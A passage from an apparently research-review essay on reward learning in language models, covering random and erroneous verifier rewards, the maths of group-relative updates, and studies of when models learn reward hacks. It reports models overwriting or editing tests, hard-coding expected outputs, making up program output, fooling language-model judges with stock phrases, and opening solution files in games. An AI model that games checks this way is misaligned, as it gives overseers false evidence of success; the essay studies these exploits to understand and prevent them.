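Doves and chickens behaved differently on the same feeding schedule. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison between two saved versions of OLMo2. The earlier version came from the end of pretraining on general web text, and the later one had also begun training on selected, task-focused text. The researchers stored answers from each version and assigned rewards at random. They then trained both versions on the same answers and rewards, with 16 runs for each combination of version and answer set. The test used newly generated arithmetic problems, which neither version could have memorised.

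| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set of answers. Both learners had the same number of wrong answers that happened to earn reward, so the argument in *Exploration vs Exploitation* cannot explain this difference. Something in the learner's earlier training must have mattered.

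In another experiment, each training question was a string of random words and symbols. In half of the runs, the prompt also kept the usual instruction to solve a maths problem and show the working. With the instruction, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 percent to 68.5 percent in the best of 32 runs. Without it, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. The instruction presumably brought out a way of answering that the model already had, which the updates could then strengthen.

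Chance still played a large part. Mao and colleagues also trained a range of saved versions in the ordinary way, on answers each version wrote during training. The version that responded best gained 26.8 points on average, but four of its eight runs produced most of that gain. Average effects across twelve versions from the later stage ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. It is therefore not surprising that Shao and colleagues saw no benefit in the finished OLMo2.

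The spread between runs is some evidence for accidental strengthening, since the copies differed only by chance. But the researchers measured accuracy, and two runs with different accuracy may have strengthened the same habit to different degrees.

### How verifier errors scale the learning signal

Fully random reward is an extreme case of verifier error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) divides such errors into two types. A random error depends only on whether the answer is right, so every wrong answer has the same chance of earning reward. A systematic error depends on something else about the problem or the answer, such as a keyword.

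For random errors, a short calculation predicts the effect on training. Let ρ⁺ be the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier rewards. Let ρ⁻ be the false negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. If a share *c* of the group is correct, the group's average reward is

*c*(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − *c*)ρ⁺ = ρ⁺ + *Jc*, where *J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

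A group-relative update depends on how far each answer is from that average:

- correct answer: (1 − ρ⁻) − (ρ⁺ + *Jc*) = *J*(1 − *c*)
- wrong answer: ρ⁺ − (ρ⁺ + *Jc*) = −*Jc*

With a perfect verifier, *J* is 1 and the two values are 1 − *c* and −*c*. Random errors multiply both values by *J*. The undeserved reward ρ⁺ cancels out because it raises the average reward by as much as it raises each answer's reward.

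Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and the verifier rewards 20 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of correct ones. Then *J* is 0.7. The average expected reward is 0.375, so a correct answer is 0.525 above average and a wrong one is 0.175 below. With a perfect verifier, they would be 0.75 above and 0.25 below. The errors shrink both values to 70 percent of their size, but correct answers still score above average and wrong ones below. Many training programs also divide by the spread of the rewards, which here would leave the signal at about 63 percent of what a perfect verifier would give.

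Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, drew a general prediction from this in January 2026. If *p* is the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards, their model gives

d*p*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Every term on the right-hand side of the equation is positive apart from *J* and the minus sign, so the sign of *J* determines whether wrong answers become more or less common. If *J* is positive, they die out, however slowly. If it is zero, the model only drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers become dominant. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to write Python, using various error rates. As predicted, accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

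In practice training is limited, so a slower start can also lead to a lower final score. Gupta and Joshi report that, at a *J* of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 under a clean verifier. The formula treats the two kinds of error as interchangeable, but they evidently affected the score differently.

The model of Rad and colleagues also implies that reward can't create a behaviour whose initial probability is zero. If several kinds of answer are correct, the one that is most common at the start eventually dominates. Both results suggest that reward amplifies old behaviour, but they partly result from the model treating each kind of answer as a separate option. In a real network, all answers depend on the same weights, so strengthening one can make another more likely.

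A coin-toss reward has false positive and false negative rates of 50 percent each, so *J* is zero and the formula predicts no systematic learning. Yet the Qwen model gained 21.4 points. The prediction may have failed because the calculation leaves out clipping and assumes that answers differ only in correctness.

### A grid of error rates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested 25 combinations of error rates on Qwen3 8B. The model wrote short Python programs, each scored on three tests. The researchers corrupted the test results during training but used correct results for the final evaluation on 90 other problems. The untrained model scored 0.487, where 1 means passing every test, and training with clean rewards raised the score to 0.900 at its best.

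| False negative rate | False positives 5% | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

All 25 settings used the same random seed (the number that fixes the chance events in a run), so small differences between cells mean little. The general pattern fits the formula, since scores fall noticeably only towards the bottom right, where *J* approaches zero.

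The bottom right cell is harder to explain, because *J* is zero there but the score is far above the untrained 0.487. One reason is that the researchers left uncorrupted a penalty of 0.25 for failing to mark off the program as code. The untrained model often ran out of space before finishing an answer, so it could improve a good deal by learning to finish and format its programs, even if it learned nothing from the test results.

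The grid also can't show whether false positives do more harm than false negatives. The researchers applied each type of error to a whole group at once. If only one type occurred, every program that the tests had scored got the same reward. If both occurred, programs that failed the tests got higher rewards than programs that passed. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the chance of either outcome.

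A better replicated experiment by Plesner and colleagues reversed all the test results in a group together, with a single probability. With three to six seeds per setting, the best scores averaged 0.896 at 20 percent noise, 0.880 at 30 percent and 0.817 at 40 percent. At 50 percent they averaged 0.599 and varied widely. Equal values of *J* can give quite different results, since the grid scored higher at the same *J*. This may be because the grid reversed only a quarter of the groups and erased the comparison in another half, whereas this experiment reversed half.

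### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues studied both types of error using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which started at about 20 percent correct and reached about 90 percent with a clean verifier.

| Error added to the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors of either kind, at 20 or 50 percent | Mostly a delay |
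| Rejecting correct answers that used a common formula mark | Delay |
| Rejecting correct answers in English | Longer delay |
| Accepting answers that were roughly right | Plateau |
| Accepting any answer with the word "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepting any answer with the word "python" | Collapse |

The difference comes from what the rewarded answers have in common. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and one of the six wrong ones contains "python". A verifier that wrongly accepts any answer containing "python" rewards these three answers, and the update makes all three more likely. In the next round, more answers contain the word and they all earn reward, so its use keeps growing.

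A random false positive rate of one in six would also reward one wrong answer on average, but that answer might contain an unusual word in one round and a subtraction mistake in the next. Over many rounds, no feature of a wrong answer earns more than any other, and wrong answers still earn less on average than correct ones, so the model learns nothing that would make the verifier err more often. With a systematic error, the verifier's error rate can rise during training. When the verifier accepted answers that were roughly right, its false positive rate climbed almost to 100 percent within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer then earned reward, and learning stalled.

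A systematic false positive is therefore a real contingency, and behaviour that triggers it is an exploit. It is closer to the pigeon experiments in which pecking a key delivered grain than to those in which grain arrived on a timer, whatever the bird did.

Systematic false negatives did less damage because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese. The OLMo model stayed in English but added repetitive words that fooled the language checker.

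The two keywords had different effects because each was part of an existing behaviour. With "Certainly", the model began an otherwise normal solution with the word. With "python", it wrote a program and made up the output, and accuracy fell to 0.6 percent in one case that Gupta and Joshi cite. The same habit had helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was good at predicting what its programs would print. In further tests with three-word phrases, the worst results came from phrases that were initially common and tended to accompany wrong answers.

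The verifier's initial error rate was a poor guide to the models' final accuracy. The verifier that accepted roughly right answers allowed them to be either above or below the true value. When Egashira and colleagues allowed errors in only one direction, the verifier initially made fewer mistakes, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because the reward now pushed them steadily towards guessing too high or too low.

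All of these errors were artificial, but language models used as verifiers have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run with a judge that tended to accept stock openings. After training, 94 percent of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:".

### Exploit examples in earlier training

If earlier training determines what reward can amplify, a few examples of an exploit in that training might be enough for reward to amplify it later. Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues' *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes an environment that can test this. The model gets several numbers and has to combine them by arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its expression in one file, and a second file contains the test that decides the reward. The model can edit both files. A separate check determines exactly whether the expression is correct, and the researchers count an exploit whenever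 the test passes but the expression is wrong.

Gupta and Joshi fine-tuned six models on worked examples, 1.2 percent of which contained an exploit, and then trained them with reinforcement learning. Two models, both from the Qwen family, began exploiting the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Their exploit rate peaked at 80 to 90 percent of attempts, and their true success rate collapsed. The other four, including a Llama model, rarely or never used exploits.

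Two of eight models learned to exploit the test without the fine-tuning, compared with two of six with it. This difference is too small to show that the examples made exploits more likely. The difference in severity was clearer, since in the two models that found the exploit without examples, true success only levelled off. Removing the exploit examples from the fine-tuning data prevented the inherited behaviour.

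*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment with exploits in 10 percent of its demonstrations, and ordinary reinforcement learning quickly produced exploits. A method that also rewarded similarity to the demonstrations, most of which were honest, kept exploits rare. The exploit earned reward in both experiments, so they don't test random reward, but they do show that an exploit can develop from old behaviour, even when that behaviour is a small part of what a model has learned.

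### Which explanation the evidence favours

The evidence favours the evolved-behaviour view that random reward amplifies existing behaviour, although in models that behaviour comes from earlier training instead of evolution. Models from different families responded differently to the same reward rule, and two versions of one model responded differently to identical answers and rewards. In the best-studied case, training strengthened a habit the model already had.

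However, that case is weaker evidence than it looks. Code was already common in the Qwen model's answers, so its increase is consistent with both explanations, and none of these experiments showed a rare habit becoming dominant under random reward. The mechanism may also have little in common with the one in pigeons. If clipping is responsible, a detail of the training program favours old habits, and without clipping the results vary by chance.

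To settle the question, an experimenter could take two models with different pretraining and train perhaps a hundred copies of each on random reward, with different draws for each copy. Before training, the experimenter would record how often each model showed each of a long list of habits, including rare ones that don't affect accuracy. Half of the runs would use clipping, and all the test problems would be new.

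If random reward only makes habits more or less common by chance, the average frequency of each habit across the copies should stay roughly the same. A habit found in 1 percent of answers would then take over in about one copy in a hundred. On the evolved-behaviour view, it would take over in nearly every copy or in almost none, depending on the model's pretraining. Using the stored answers and rewards from Mao and colleagues would make the comparison stricter, because both models could learn from the same chance pairings of answers and rewards.

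## Are exploits more common when honest success is rare?

The scarcity view and the payoff view both predict more exploits on problems that a model rarely solves honestly. Several groups tested this prediction in 2026, and most of their results agree with it. The cause is harder to establish, because a harder problem makes reward rarer and at the same time lowers the payoff of honest work and, in group-relative training, gives each reward more weight.

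### What one reward counts for on a hard problem

If a model writes *G* answers to one problem, and a share *q* of them earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each rewarded answer scores 1 − *q* above average. The most common version of the group-relative update, known as GRPO, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. For these scores the standard deviation is

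√(*Gq*(1 − *q*) / (*G* − 1))

Dividing 1 − *q* by it gives the advantage of a rewarded answer, which determines how strongly the update reinforces that answer:

*A* = √((*G* − 1)(1 − *q*) / (*Gq*))

An unrewarded answer scores *q* below average, and the same division gives it an advantage of −√((*G* − 1)*q* / (*G*(1 − *q*))).

In groups of eight answers, a rewarded answer has an advantage of about 1.9 when 20 percent of answers earn reward, but only 0.7 when 64 percent do.

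| Rewarded answers out of eight | Advantage of each | Without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

In a group of eight answers to a hard problem, the only rewarded answer may be an exploit. The update then reinforces it seven times as strongly as it would if six honest answers had also earned reward. If the other seven answers were all honest and rewarded, all eight would have the same score and the update would not reinforce the exploit.

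*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems with very low and very high success rates alike. The weight is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the success rate, so it is 2 at a rate of 50 percent and 3.3 at both 10 and 90 percent. The division is therefore not the reason a reward counts more on a hard problem than on an easy one. In a variant called Dr. GRPO, which leaves the division out, the only reward in a group of eight attempts still counts seven times as much as each reward in a group with seven.

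*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the update understates the value of a reward on a hard problem. The model learns nothing from groups without any reward, so it learns only from groups where success was more common than usual. For example, if the true chance of reward is 10 percent, groups of eight with at least one reward have an average success rate of about 18 percent. This bias reduces the difference in a reward's value between hard and easy problems but doesn't remove it.

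### Predicting which exploit comes first

An update can reinforce an exploit only if the model produces it and the verifier accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined these two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers that show the pattern × share of those that the verifier wrongly accepts

Their verifiers were judges, language models that compare an answer with a reference solution. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, and the researchers studied 14 patterns of this kind. The small model they trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced one of these patterns by itself in only 19 of its 174,760 answers.

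The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples, and they rotated these percentages across three versions of the model, so a pattern that a judge often accepted was common in one version and rare in another.

They then trained the model against seven judges, in 36 runs of 300 steps each. The judge's verdict was the only reward, while a separate program checked which answers were correct. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of wrong answers that showed it and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive tests.

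In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the pattern's starting frequency multiplied by the judge's acceptance rate for it. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in six of these runs and the highest starting frequency in two. In five runs it ranked first on neither measure, and only their product identified it.

A later run shows how the calculation works. The judge accepted pattern A 61 percent of the time and pattern B 90 percent of the time. Before training, the model produced A in 2.13 percent of its answers and B in 0.59 percent. Each training step covered 32 problems with eight answers each, or 256 answers in all, so the expected numbers of rewarded answers per step were

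- pattern A: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3
- pattern B: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4

In one of six runs with only two planted patterns, the model began exploiting pattern A at step 60, even though pattern B was better at fooling the judge. Across the six runs, the two patterns together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. The researchers chose each pair so that exposure and one of the simpler measures would predict different patterns, and they recorded their predictions before training. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model would exploit, and exploitation began within the predicted range of steps.

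Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time until exploitation began. By then, each exploited pattern in the main runs had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. By contrast, the mice in Burke and colleagues' experiments needed about the same training time however far apart their rewards were. The model runs therefore show no sign that a model learns more from an exploit's rewards because they are rare.

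Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, the model later began exploiting a second pattern, which the judge accepted more often than the first. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the group's changing average. Once an exploit fills most of a group, the average approaches that exploit's own acceptance rate, and only a pattern with a higher rate can score above it. The model can switch only if it still produces the better pattern at that point. In the run with patterns A and B, the model had stopped producing B by then, and it stayed with A. A learner can thus settle on an exploit that is not the most rewarding one available, which is consistent with the payoff view.

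Blocking an exploit did little to stop exploitation. When the researchers repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the model had exploited, the model began exploiting another pattern only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

### The same exploit on hard and easy problems

In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the model exploited the judge only when it trained on hard problems. They sorted the problems by having the untrained model answer each one eight times. It solved the hard problems once or twice and the easy ones five to seven times. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in which set the model trained on. In seven pairs, the model exploited the judge when trained on the hard problems but not the easy ones. In the other five, it did so on neither set.

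A shortage of opportunities on the easy problems does not explain this. Some patterns there had exposures as high as 9.4 and never became common, whereas exploitation on the hard problems began at exposures as low as 1.92. The judges were also equally easy to fool on both sets, accepting 14.7 percent of the answers with planted patterns in each.

Exploits competed with fewer other rewarded answers on hard problems than on easy ones. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19 to 23 percent of all answers to hard problems and 61 to 67 percent of those to easy ones. By the formula above, a rewarded exploit had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

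The attempts that the judge rejects matter too, because they push the other way. If the judge accepts a share *a* of the answers that show a pattern, the average advantage of producing it is approximately

√((*G* − 1)/*G*) × (*a* − *q*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

The sign of an exploit's average advantage depends only on whether *a* is larger than *q*, that is, whether the exploit earns reward more often than the average answer. Pattern A, which is accepted 61 percent of the time, has an average advantage of about 0.92 when 21 percent of all answers earn reward and −0.06 when 64 percent do. The same exploit therefore becomes more common on hard problems and slowly becomes less common on easy ones.

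Lyu and colleagues multiplied a version of this quantity by the pattern's starting frequency and compared the result with exposure. The new score ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 99.3 percent of the time, against 97.4 percent for exposure. The improvement came mostly from the easy problems, where the new score was lower for patterns the model produced often but never exploited. This is good evidence for the payoff view, although it comes from one small model with planted exploits. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, and the researchers did not train on sets drawn from a single source.

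Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied an exploit that nobody had planted. They trained Qwen3-4B to solve programming problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding. The prompt included the name of the function that would test the program. If the model's answer defined a function with the same name, that function replaced the real tests. A program earned 3 points for passing either the real tests or the model's replacement, and any program that compiled earned half a point.

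The researchers made three sets of 992 problems, which the untrained model solved 20, 38 and 49 percent of the time, and did ten training runs of 400 steps on each set. They classed a run as exploiting if exploits came to outnumber correct answers. All ten runs on the hardest set met this criterion, compared with six of ten on the easiest set, where exploits overtook correct answers about 70 steps later on average.

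With only ten runs per set, a split at least as uneven as ten against six would occur about 9 percent of the time even if difficulty had no effect. The difference in timing is statistically stronger. When the runs on the easiest set were continued to 800 steps, exploit rates hardly changed, so easier problems seem to have prevented exploitation in some runs rather than just delayed it.

Those runs are hard to explain with the simplest form of the payoff view. Replacing the tests could earn full reward on any problem, so the exploit earned more than honest work on all three sets. A learner that always ended up with the most rewarded behaviour should have adopted it in every run. The most likely explanation is that the model has to come across the exploit while it is still trying different kinds of answer. If honest answers earn enough reward early on, the model may settle on them before the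 exploit has succeeded often enough to become common.

In *Countdown-Code*, exploits appeared just as honest success levelled off or fell. The levelling off fits the idea that models turn to exploits when honest work stops improving. But the falls could just as well have happened because exploits replaced honest answers, so the timing doesn't show which came first.

### Problem order and the number of attempts

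*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports the largest collection of runs. The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3 on programming problems in 325 runs, covering 33 training set-ups and more than 19 million attempts. Most runs had the same loophole as those of Wong and colleagues, but in 20 runs a program could instead earn full reward by passing only the examples shown in the prompt. The paper defines onset as the first step at which at least half of all attempts were exploits.

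A model's exploit rate before training did not determine when it reached onset. Some models with higher starting rates took much longer to reach onset than others that had hardly exploited at all, and even repeated runs of the same set-up reached it at different times. This is compatible with exposure being a good predictor, because Lyu and colleagues compared patterns under one training set-up and also found that starting frequency alone predicted poorly. In the runs where passing the examples in the prompt was enough, honest but faulty programs that happened to pass them were common at first. Programs with the expected outputs hard-coded were much rarer at first but eventually dominated.

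To predict onset, Deng and colleagues built a simulator, also called SimHack. For each problem it stores the probability that the model will answer correctly, use an exploit or do neither. At each simulated step it draws a batch of attempts from these probabilities and weights each outcome by its group-relative advantage. It then adjusts the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the batch. The researchers estimated the size of these adjustments from ten real runs of the smaller model.

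They used the result to predict the median onset for eight set-ups with the larger model, with an average error of 11.3 percent. Estimating the median from five real runs of the same set-up gave a larger error of 23.5 percent. A simulator this simple can evidently capture much of what determines onset, as long as rewards on one problem can affect behaviour on others.

The onset of exploitation came earlier with more attempts per problem. Deng and colleagues suggest that a larger group of attempts is more likely to contain a rare exploit. If one attempt in 200 is an exploit, a group of 16 has a 7.7 percent chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 27 percent chance. The number of attempts doesn't change how hard the problems are, so this effect comes from the discovery of exploits rather than from scarce success. A step with 64 attempts per problem also contains four times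 as many attempts in total as a step with 16, so the extra training data may explain part of the acceleration.

The model also began exploiting earlier when it worked through the problems from easy to hard than with many other orders. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that easier problems protect against exploits. Wong and colleagues replaced hard problems with easier ones, which made honest success more common throughout training, while Deng and colleagues kept the same problems and moved the hard ones to the end.

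Suppose a model solves half of its problems 80 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. If the problems are mixed together, its honest success rate is about 45 percent throughout training. If the easier ones come first, the average is the same, but the rate is 80 percent in the first half of training and 10 percent in the second. A model that comes across an exploit in the second half then has few honest successes to compete with it. Deng and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation.

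The explanation holds only if rewarding honest solutions to easy problems reduces exploits on hard ones. The order of the problems doesn't change the comparison within a group, but a reward for solving an easy problem may strengthen a general habit of writing real solutions. Neither research team tested this directly. If it is right, the average difficulty of the problems matters less than how often the model succeeds honestly at the time it discovers an exploit.

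The researchers also used the simulator to choose four problem orders of their own design. In real training, these delayed the onset of exploits by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four ordinary orders, and the model was slightly better at solving problems honestly before the exploits began.

### Finished models on harder tasks

Difficulty can also lead to exploits after training has ended. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave text-based games to five trained models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model could also browse files containing the solution and the game's source code, which had a deliberate bug. The researchers recorded an exploit whenever the model opened the solution or used the bug.

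They used three games at five levels of difficulty:

| Game | What made it harder | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle (guess a five-letter word) | Fewer guesses | 6 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi (move a stack of disks) | More disks | 3 | 7 |
| 15-puzzle (slide tiles into order) | More shuffling | 5 moves | 50 moves |

Each model played each game ten times at every difficulty level. In most combinations of model and game, the exploit rate rose steadily with difficulty.

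The experiment did not update the models' weights, so larger advantages on hard problems cannot explain the rise. The models also had no memory of earlier games, so they were responding to difficulty within a single game. Their earlier training may have taught them to do so, but the experiment cannot show which part of that training was responsible.

A harder game can also last longer, which gives a model more time to come across the files. The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 127 moves with seven disks, compared with seven moves with three. Wordle is a better test here because its harder levels allow fewer guesses. In one game with two guesses, a model read the source code, found a bug that revealed letters of the secret word, and then opened the file with the answer. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sometimes open a file out of curiosity, but curiosity alone wouldn't explain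 why the rate rises with difficulty.

In another of their experiments, the models used the solution less when the researchers hid it deeper among the files or encrypted it. In a second, telling a model that another would replace it if it lost made little difference, and two of the models exploited less. A threat makes any win more important, honest or not, while a harder game lowers only the chance of winning honestly. The models thus responded mainly to changes in how honest play compared with the exploit, as the payoff view predicts.

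Results from other tests of finished models are mostly consistent with this. None of the 13 models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) exploited less on harder versions of the benchmark's tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which covers eight models and 20 tasks, found that more models tended to attempt exploits on harder tasks. It rates a task as harder when its rewards are more widely spread, which is typical of tasks that models sometimes solve and sometimes fail. A task that no model ever solved would have a narrow spread and count as easy, so this result provides little evidence about the hardest tasks.

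*Countdown-Code* reports an exception. Models that had learned to exploit did so less on LeetCode problems than on a simpler set. The exploit was apparently harder to carry out on LeetCode. Harder problems should increase exploits only if they make honest work harder without making the exploit equally hard.

*Breaking Bad* (2026) describes a possible mechanism inside the models. Its experiments tracked an internal signal associated with a task going badly. On programming tasks with contradictory tests, where honest success is impossible, the signal rose before an exploit. It also rose on tasks the model could have solved honestly, although one of those experiments included only five runs with exploits. The paper interprets the signal as a pressure that builds during an attempt and makes an exploit more likely, with no fixed level that triggers one.

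### More variation, stronger updates or a better payoff

Harder problems might lead to exploits by making a model's attempts more varied. Pigeons peck more widely when they expect little food, but none of the training experiments recorded whether attempts became more varied before an exploit had earned any reward. Lyu and colleagues found that planted patterns became rarer during training unless the judge accepted them, so scarce reward alone evidently did not spread them. Variation may matter more for models like those Roth and colleagues tested. If a model already looks for other routes when a task is hard before training begins, hard problems will produce more exploits that training can reinforce.

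The effects of stronger updates and higher rewards are hard to separate because the advantage compares an exploit's reward with those of the other answers in its group. Roughly, an exploit's relative reward determines whether it becomes more or less common, and the size of the advantage determines how fast.

The comparison matters even without groups. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed an idealised form of training in which the weights always move in the direction that raises average reward fastest. Let *p* be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and *h* the share of those that are exploits. They prove that the logarithm of the ratio of exploits to correct answers changes at the rate

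*p*(1 − *p*)(*L* + *hD*)

The term *D* measures how much the changes that favour exploits differ from those that favour correct answers, and it is never negative. The term *L* is positive if changes that favour correct answers over failures also favour exploits over correct answers. When *L* is negative, it works against exploits.

Suppose 2 percent of a model's answers are exploits. If another 8 percent are correct, *p* is 0.1 and *h* is 0.2, so *D* is multiplied by 0.018. If 48 percent are correct, *p* is 0.5 and *h* is 0.04, so *D* is multiplied by 0.010. With the same *D*, this part of the pressure towards exploits is 1.8 times as strong when honest success is rare. It also grows as exploits make up a larger share of the rewarded answers. The overall effect depends on *L* too, which could cancel or reverse it.

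Some evidence suggests that how easy an exploit is to use affects when a model adopts it more than whether it does. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained a model on mathematics problems whose prompts gave away the answer, either directly or as a calculation of one to three steps, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. The model learned to use the direct answer within a few training steps and took longer when the calculation was more complicated, but it eventually earned nearly full reward in every case. Similarly, when Wong and colleagues gave credit for each test passed, early exploits had a smaller advantage and took over slightly later, though the delay could have been due to chance.

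A better experiment would make reward rare without making honest work any less worthwhile in comparison with the exploit. Imagine problems that a model solves 64 percent of the time, with an exploit that the verifier accepts 90 percent of the time. In some runs, the verifier would withhold 70 percent of all rewards at random, from honest answers and exploits alike. Other runs would use problems that the model solves only 19 percent of the time, with the exploit still accepted 90 percent of the time. For groups of eight in which exploits are still rare, the formulas give roughly these values:

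| Condition | Honest answers that earn reward | Exploits that earn reward | Advantage of one rewarded answer | Average advantage of trying the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 64% | 90% | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Easy problems, most rewards withheld | 19% | 27% | 1.92 | 0.19 |
| Hard problems | 19% | 90% | 1.92 | 1.68 |

Withholding rewards gives each remaining reward as much weight as it would have on a hard problem, but it cuts the exploit's average advantage by more than half. If exploits spread because of their relative payoff, they should spread more slowly in these runs than in the ordinary easy ones. If scarce reward itself encourages exploits, or if a few large updates matter more than the average, these runs should look more like the hard ones.

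To isolate the effect of update strength, the experimenter could repeat the hard-problem runs with every advantage multiplied by 0.3. Trying the exploit would then have about the same average advantage as on the easy problems, but it would still earn far more reward than honest work. If exploits took over later but in just as many runs, update strength would explain when they take over, and the gap in reward would explain whether they do.

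Testing the role of variation requires a separate experiment in which the verifier never rewards the exploit. The experimenter would train the model on hard and easy problems and record how much its attempts varied and how often it tried the exploit. If exploit attempts became more common only on the hard problems, reward for the exploit could not explain the increase.

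## Does rewarding steps cause more exploits than rewarding results?

Developers can make reward less scarce by rewarding steps toward a result as well as the result itself. If scarce reward encourages exploits, rewarding steps should reduce them. But an agent might also repeat a rewarded step instead of finishing the task, as the boat in CoastRunners did with its targets. Experiments have found some evidence for both effects.

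### Shaping animals and shaping programs

Animal trainers have long rewarded steps. To teach a pigeon to peck a key, a trainer might first give it grain for turning towards the key, then only for walking up to it, and finally only for touching it with its beak. Psychologists call this shaping by successive approximation. Once the bird performs one step reliably, the trainer stops rewarding that step, so the pigeon can't go on collecting grain just for turning. Behaviour also varies more when expected food doesn't come, and one of the variations may be the next step.

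In machine learning, the reward function usually stays the same throughout training, so a step that earns reward at the beginning still earns it at the end. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), constantly adjusting a reward may be practical with a pet or a child, but this is less clear for a robot or an algorithm. In one of their examples, a robot footballer earns an extra reward for getting the ball, and the rewards for touching it can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

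The best-known case comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a distant goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

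Rough arithmetic shows why circling earned so much reward. Suppose the goal is a kilometre away and each metre of approach earns one point. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the agent gets about 60 metres closer during one half of each lap and 60 metres further away during the other. Since it loses no points for moving away, it earns about 60 points a lap. After 17 laps, it has more points for approaching than it would have earned by riding all the way to the goal, and it can keep circling.

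A designer could prevent this by rewarding each step only once per attempt, as Molinghen and Lenaerts did when they rewarded each agent's first crossing of a laser beam. Alternatively, the designer could take the reward back whenever the agent undoes the step.

### Step rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly how much to take back. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. A move from *s* to *s′* then earns an extra reward on top of the original one:

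*F*(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it comes one step later and 8.1 when it comes two steps later.

Along a route through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

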